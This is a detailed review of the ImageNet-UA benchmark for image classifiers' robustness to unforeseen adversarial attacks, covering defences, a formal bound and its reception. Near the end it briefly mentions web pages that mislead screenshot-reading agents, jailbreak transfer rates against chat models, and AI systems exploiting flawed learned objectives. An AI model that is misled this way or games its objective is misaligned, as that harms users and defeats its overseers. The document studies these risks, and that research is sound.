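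DINOv2's lead over the adversarially trained ViT-base depends on one attack, Kaleidoscope. Without it, ViT-base would lead 28.3 to 25.1. The choice of attacks matters far more here than random variation in them, since repeated runs on two ResNet-50 networks gave standard deviations of 0.1 points or less.

### Random distortions and deliberate ones

Like the L2-trained ResNet-50, the L∞-trained one does poorly on unoptimised distortions. With random hidden variables, its accuracy was 40.6%, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both adversarially trained networks also had higher error rates than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C.

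The hardened networks' lower clean accuracy explains this. Random distortions lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 21 points and the hardened networks' by only 13 or 14, but the hardened networks started about 20 points lower. Adversarial training therefore made them less sensitive to random distortions but worse at labelling photographs in general, and when there is no attacker, that loss is larger than the benefit.

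Attacks made without access to the model lower accuracy more than random hidden variables do, but less than attacks optimised against the model itself. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on a small ConvNeXt-V2 using 1,000 images. Its accuracy was 82.1% on clean images, 74.7% with random hidden variables, 67.7% under attacks optimised against a ResNet-50 and then reused, and 12.2% under attacks optimised against the ConvNeXt-V2. UA2 scores are based on this last, white-box kind of attack.

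### Can people still read the pictures?

To check that the attacks leave the true label unchanged, Kaufmann and colleagues showed the medium-strength images to paid raters. Four raters saw each image and either picked a label from a short list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer counted.

The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and, according to the paper, 91.2% of attacked ones, though the plain mean of the eight attack results is 90.8%. For seven of the attacks, their accuracy was between 90.0% and 93.4%. For Glitch, only 80.2% of answers were correct and 16.0% of images were rated corrupted or ambiguous. Glitch therefore breaks the condition on labels for a substantial minority of pictures, and a network's errors on those pictures are weak evidence about its security.

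The study is good evidence that the other seven attacks preserve the label, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that networks remain far below human performance on the benchmark. The example screen shown to raters offers only four labels, including a Granny Smith apple and a saxophone, while an ImageNet classifier has to choose among 1,000. If people had to choose among the same 1,000 labels, they would probably still outperform the networks, but by a smaller margin than in these figures.

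### DINOv2 and the stronger attack

DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy against L∞ attacks looks odd next to the zeros of the other networks without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues investigated with AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed to work without hand-tuning. One of them is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and another aims at specific wrong labels in turn. The researchers ran these two on DINOv2 and on the L∞-trained ResNet-50:

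| L∞ limit | ResNet-50, PGD (%) | ResNet-50, AutoAttack (%) | DINOv2, PGD (%) | DINOv2, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.0 |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by only three to six points but reduced DINOv2's to zero. The PGD results alone had already suggested a problem, because quadrupling the perturbation limit halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but hardly changed DINOv2's. A working attack should do much more damage at the larger limit. PGD was evidently failing on some images even though changes that would fool DINOv2 existed.

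This casts doubt on DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7, because all eight attacks use PGD to search their hidden variables. If PGD got stuck when searching pixel values, it may also have got stuck when searching Wood's displacements or Kaleidoscope's colours. This is an inference, because the paper reports AutoAttack results only for L∞ changes to pixels.

Judging by the individual scores, the problem seems to affect some attacks more than others. DINOv2 scores 42.6% against Elastic, almost the same as the 42.5% of a ConvNeXt-V2 network on which L∞ PGD worked well. Its 14.3% against JPEG looks more suspicious, because other networks without adversarial training score about zero and the figure is close to DINOv2's misleading L∞ score. If the true JPEG accuracy were zero, DINOv2's UA2 would fall to 25.9, level with the adversarially trained ViT-base. An error in the Kaleidoscope score could remove its lead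 altogether.

Researchers could test this directly. The hidden variables obey L2 or L∞ limits, so the self-adjusting version of PGD could search them too.

Later work confirms that DINOv2 has almost no resistance to small pixel changes, and that ordinary PGD is enough to show it. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked eight DINOv2 models of four sizes, and none kept more than 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, brought the smallest model from 94.89% to 0.00% on Pascal VOC, a smaller image collection, with an L∞ limit of only 3/255. Their PGD took steps about a quarter the size of those in the 2023 benchmark, which may partly explain why it succeeded, though the images and the classifier were different too.

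Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that DINOv2 tolerated flipping, blurring and compression but failed against deliberate attacks. They use "robustness" for tolerance of ordinary image damage and "security" for resistance to attack. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor is also robust in this sense, with the best ImageNet-C results among the models compared. The ResNet-50 results show why those scores don't establish how well it would resist an attacker.

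Averaging over many attacks can also make self-supervised networks look safer than they are. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested seven of them (including the original DINO but not DINOv2) and one network trained on labels. Over more than thirty attacks, the best self-supervised network averaged 40.5% accuracy and the label-trained one averaged 34.5%. But the average included weak attacks, such as changing a single pixel. Under the stronger L∞ PGD settings, all eight networks fell to 1.5% or less.

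## How was the work received, and have defences improved since?

OpenAI published its blog post on 22 August 2019, a day after the first version of the paper appeared, and early press coverage mostly repeated the post. Synced's *OpenAI Method Evaluates Model Defense Against Unforeseen Adversarial Examples* and Neurohive's *UAR* presented the score as the work of OpenAI researchers, though the two lead authors came from Stanford and Columbia. Kang discussed the paper on the Data Skeptic podcast, in the episode *Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*.

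The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah, was more critical. Cody Wild, who summarised the paper, did not find the result very surprising, because attackers had been finding ways around new defences for years, which already suggested that defences were narrow. Wild praised the team for treating the lack of transfer as the central problem and for calibrating the attacks so that others could compare them. Shah took the paper as a call to stop concentrating on Lp attacks, in line with a recent response to another paper on adversarial examples. Hendrycks had co-written that response, so the agreement was not independent.

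L2 training helped substantially against both Gabor and Snow in the June 2020 results, so Wild's summary is too harsh in claiming that Lp training "provides little value" against such attacks.

The Center for AI Safety covered the 2023 version in the tenth issue of its ML Safety Newsletter. Hendrycks and three of his co-authors worked there, so this was largely the team's own account. The newsletter calls DINOv2 the most robust model but doesn't mention that a stronger attack cut its accuracy against small pixel changes to zero.

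It is unclear whether any version of the paper passed peer review. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists the 2023 version, titled *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023), with ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as the venue and September 2023 as the date. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn and meets the following spring, so that date fits a submission better than a published paper. Kaufmann and colleagues name no venue in their notes on the preprint.

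### A formal definition and a bound

Other researchers had taken up the idea by then. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) credited the 2019 paper with the term "unforeseen attack" but noted that it had no formal definition. Some researchers used it for any attack missing from training, and others for attacks stronger than those in training. Dai and colleagues presented their own definition that year at NeurIPS, another leading conference.

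In their notation, a threat model N assigns to each image x a set N(x) of images that the attacker can turn it into. The set always includes x itself. The expected loss of a classifier f against this attacker is

L_N(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ],

where ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The designer trains against a source threat model S, and the real attacker uses a target threat model T. If every image in T(x) is also in S(x), the designer has foreseen the attack. If T(x) contains all of S(x) and more, the attack is unforeseen.

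Snow alone does not fit this definition because it is not a bigger version of an L2 attack. T must represent an attacker who can use either L2 changes or snow. This is realistic, since people who learn a new method don't forget the old ones, but such an attacker is harder to defend against than those in ImageNet-UA, where each attack runs separately.

Dai and colleagues then asked when a low loss against S implies a low loss against T. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer that turns those numbers into a label. The variation of h is the furthest apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image, averaged over images:

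V(h, N) = E over (x, y) of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

Their theorem amounts to the bound

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T).

Here σ limits how much the final layer's output can change for a given change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change for a given change in that output.

The most damaging image in T(x) and the untouched photograph x both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition of V. Their losses therefore differ by at most ρσ times that maximum. An attacker limited to S can always leave the photograph alone, so the loss against S is at least the loss on x. Averaging over photographs gives the bound.

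A designer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" caps the variation under T in terms of the variation under S, and that this cap shrinks towards zero as the variation under S does. Under that assumption, a designer can narrow the gap by keeping the features steady under the attack used in training. Their method, variation regularisation (VR), adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with V(h, S).

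The theorem's result depends mostly on the assumption. Features that barely change under faint pixel noise could still change a lot under fog, and the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise. It is also easy to make features steady by sacrificing accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same features has no variation but can't tell one class from another. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether VR helps in practice.

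### How the specialised defences score

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi had proposed a different approach in 2020, perceptual adversarial training (PAT). It replaces the Lp limit on the training attack with a limit on how different the altered image would look to a person. PAT estimates this difference by comparing the internal activations that the original and altered images produce in an image classifier. The training attack can then recolour or warp the image as well as add noise, provided the estimated difference stays small.

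By the stricter definition, PAT's early successes were only partly against unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues noted that the perceptual attack was the strongest in the original tests and covered much of what the others could do. ImageNet-UA is a harder test because its designers built attacks such as Wood and Kaleidoscope without reference to PAT.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the examination in 2023. They tested PAT with and without VR on ImageNet-100, and two further defences on CIFAR-10:

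- Meta Noise Generation (MNG) trains a generator to produce the noise that best teaches a classifier to resist several Lp attacks at once.
- PixMix involves no attacker. It blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures, and Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training.

The table gives their UA2 scores (average accuracy over the eight core attacks) beside those of networks with ordinary Lp training. Scores from the two image collections aren't comparable.

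| Images | Training | Clean (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | none | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2, 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT with VR | 69.4 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG | 88.9 | 51.1 |
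| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 (second network) | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

The main text of the 2023 paper overstates two of these gains. It reports that PAT raised UA2 from 22.6, the best result of Lp training, to 26.2, but the best Lp-trained network in the appendix scores 25.0, so PAT's lead is 1.2 points. Retraining the networks could easily change scores by that much, and the team checked only the random variation from the attacks' starting points. PAT does look better on clean photographs, where it leads by 3.4 points.

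The error for MNG is much bigger. The text compares its score of 51.1 with a "best" Lp baseline of 21.4, a gain of almost 30 points. But the L∞-trained network in the same appendix table scores 39.8, which reduces the gain to 11.3 points. The row for the 21.4 baseline may also be mislabelled, because it shows 95.5% clean accuracy after L2 training at size 2, while another network trained at half that size kept only 82.3%.

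Even the 11.3 figure overstates MNG's advantage, because the L2-trained network with 82.3% clean accuracy has a UA2 of 45.8, only about five points below MNG. Ordinary L∞ training on the very large set of generated images matched MNG's score, with 92.4% clean accuracy against MNG's 88.9%, so a designer who has access to the extra images may not need MNG. Kaufmann and colleagues left scaling MNG to full ImageNet for future work.

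VR raised PAT's score on ImageNet-UA by 3.3 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.6 points. In their own experiments, Dai and colleagues had reported a much larger gain over PAT, 21%, against attacks limited by perceptual distance, which are close to the ones PAT trains on. The smaller gain on ImageNet-UA would be expected if features kept steady under one attack stay only partly steady under others.

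The most encouraging result came from adding PixMix to L∞ training, which raised UA2 by 7.8 points when the training perturbations were smaller and by 6.0 when they were larger. Clean accuracy, which defences usually lower, also rose by two or three points. However, these tests used only CIFAR-10, and defences have often worked better on its tiny images than on full-size photographs.

Defences have improved since 2019, but mostly by single digits. Attacks still succeed against the best-scoring defences in the table about half the time on CIFAR-10 and about 70% of the time on ImageNet-100.

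### Judging a defence by its worst attack

MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard that Dai and others released in 2023, comes closer than ImageNet-UA to the worst-case scoring that Tramèr and Boneh favoured. It covers nine types of attack, including Lp attacks, warps and colour changes, at twenty strengths each, and reports models' average performance and their performance against the most damaging attack. *Position*, a 2024 paper led by Dai, cites an accuracy of 3.30% for the best available defence against the worst attack in that group's benchmarking, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten labels.

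Scoring each model the same way, by its result against its most damaging attack, also changes the results on ImageNet-UA. The L∞-trained ViT-base gets only 8.1%, the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base 2.5% and ConvNeXt-V2-large zero. DINOv2 scores highest, with 14.2% against Snow, if its scores can be trusted. All of these figures could be lower still if the attacker could choose a different attack for each image.

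Numbers like these led Dai and her co-authors to question whether robustness, as usually defined, is the right goal. They think it unlikely that one fixed model can ever withstand all current and future attacks. They also note that the usual definition counts a successful attack as a loss for the defender and doesn't cover what the defender should do next. They propose "adversarial resilience" instead, which treats defence as a process over time.

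A resilient defence has to keep its error on existing attacks below a limit δ_k. When an attacker introduces a new type of attack at time t′, the defence's error may rise, but only to a looser limit, δ_u. Within a short time Δt, the defender must produce an updated model whose error is back below δ_k with the new attack included. Accuracy on unaltered inputs has to stay high throughout.

An ad blocker fits this model well because its developer can release an update after advertisers get past it. Tests like ImageNet-UA would still be useful, since δ_u limits the harm an unforeseen attack can do before the update arrives. If a defence scores zero against a new attack, the attacker can keep using it unhindered for all of Δt, the time before the update.

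Dai and her co-authors distinguish an easier problem, in which the defender learns how each new attack works, from the full one, in which the defender sees only the altered inputs. Even the easier problem is difficult. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report that the obvious method, naively training the existing model a little further on each new attack, weakens the model against the attacks it had already learned to resist.

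### What recent papers test instead

Kaufmann and colleagues complained that researchers could not properly compare defences against unseen attacks because they had no standard benchmark and too few attacks. Papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest this is still true.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which choices of architecture, pretraining and optimisation help against perturbations not seen in training. Its test set has common corruptions and twelve optimised attacks, four for each of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. The optimised attacks come from AutoAttack, which makes them a more reliable test than the plain PGD used in UA2, but the set includes none outside the Lp norms.

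*Generalist++* (2025) reports better resistance to "previously unseen threats" than earlier training methods achieve. These threats are corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, that are not optimised against the model. Good results on them are welcome, but the ImageNet-UA tests with random distortions showed that such results are weak evidence of robustness to attackers.

Another option is a detector, which flags suspicious images instead of trying to label them correctly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one trained on images from two attacks. Its accuracy on four other attacks was between 93.5% and 97.5%. The paper's claim that it consistently beat the alternatives is nearly right, but one older detector scored 94.5% to its 93.5% on one of the four. When the attacked images came from a different network, its accuracy on three of these attacks was between 87% and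 95%, while the best alternative reached at most 77%.

These figures are much better than any UA2 score, but the task is easier because the attacked images were optimised to fool a classifier without regard to the detector. ImageNet-UA lets the attacker use the full details of the defence, and an attacker who did so here would look for images that fool both at once.

None of these comparisons uses ImageNet-UA. Wang, Wei and colleagues did use the Snow and Fog attacks in 2025, but for training. These few papers can't prove that nobody uses the benchmark, but they do show that it hasn't become the common standard its designers wanted.

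### The case for its importance to AI safety

The 2023 paper ends with an appendix on existential risk, a questionnaire from earlier work by Hendrycks. In it, Kaufmann and colleagues argue that advanced AI systems may be highly creative at finding weaknesses in software and in other AI systems. They compare attacks on these weaknesses to "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the defender doesn't yet know about.

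Their most concrete example is biological screening. Somebody could use AI to design a biological weapon that evades screening tools, so those tools need to withstand evasion attempts their developers never saw. Resilience in Dai's sense would help less here than with ad blocking, because updating the tool a week later doesn't recall a dangerous order that has already gone through.

Another example is AI systems that learn by maximising a neural network's score, which stands in for what people want. A system that searches hard enough may find behaviour that scores highly without being good, much as PGD finds an image that a classifier mislabels. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that extreme optimisation of such a flawed objective could be catastrophic.

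The Center for AI Safety's newsletter adds the example of an AI agent that works from screenshots, which a web page could mislead with a specially designed background. The page's owner would usually have no access to the agent's internals, and attacks reused from another network did far less damage than white-box attacks in the 2023 tests. This is only modestly reassuring, because the same newsletter describes text attacks developed on the open model Llama 2 that got past the safeguards of GPT-4 in 47% of cases and PaLM-2 in 66%, though Claude 2 in only 2.1%.

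The team tested only image classifiers, so extending the findings to biological screening, learned objectives or agents is an argument by analogy. The analogy is plausible for screening tools, which are also classifiers, but a designer of dangerous sequences has to preserve a biological function, which is a very different constraint from keeping an image of a swan recognisable.

Spam filtering offers a closer comparison, since the filter also has to catch text from people trying to evade it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports tests of a filter built on the language model BERT and trained on a limited class of altered messages. Against new attacks of the same class, it came within 2.3 percentage points of a filter trained on all the attacks. Protection against other classes was much weaker and uneven, especially for attacks that alter how characters are encoded. Kang and colleagues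 found a similar pattern in images, which gives some support to the view that narrow transfer also occurs in other kinds of data.

Researchers who test language models face a similar problem. Stephen Casper, speaking in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, describes a gap between the failures that developers find and the ones they don't foresee, which persists because nobody can try every possible input. He wants to shrink the gap and estimate its size. His approach gives testers more power than a real attacker would have, by letting them alter a model's weights or internal activations. A model that withstands this may also withstand ordinary attacks nobody has thought of, but that hypothesis needs testing.

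Kaufmann and colleagues also claim that work on unforeseen robustness is unlikely to speed up AI capabilities much, since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Their own results make this less certain. Larger and more modern networks had higher UA2 scores without any adversarial training, so a developer can raise a model's score partly by building a better classifier. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge in the questionnaire that making learned objectives harder to exploit could also make training on those objectives more effective, which would improve capabilities along with safety.
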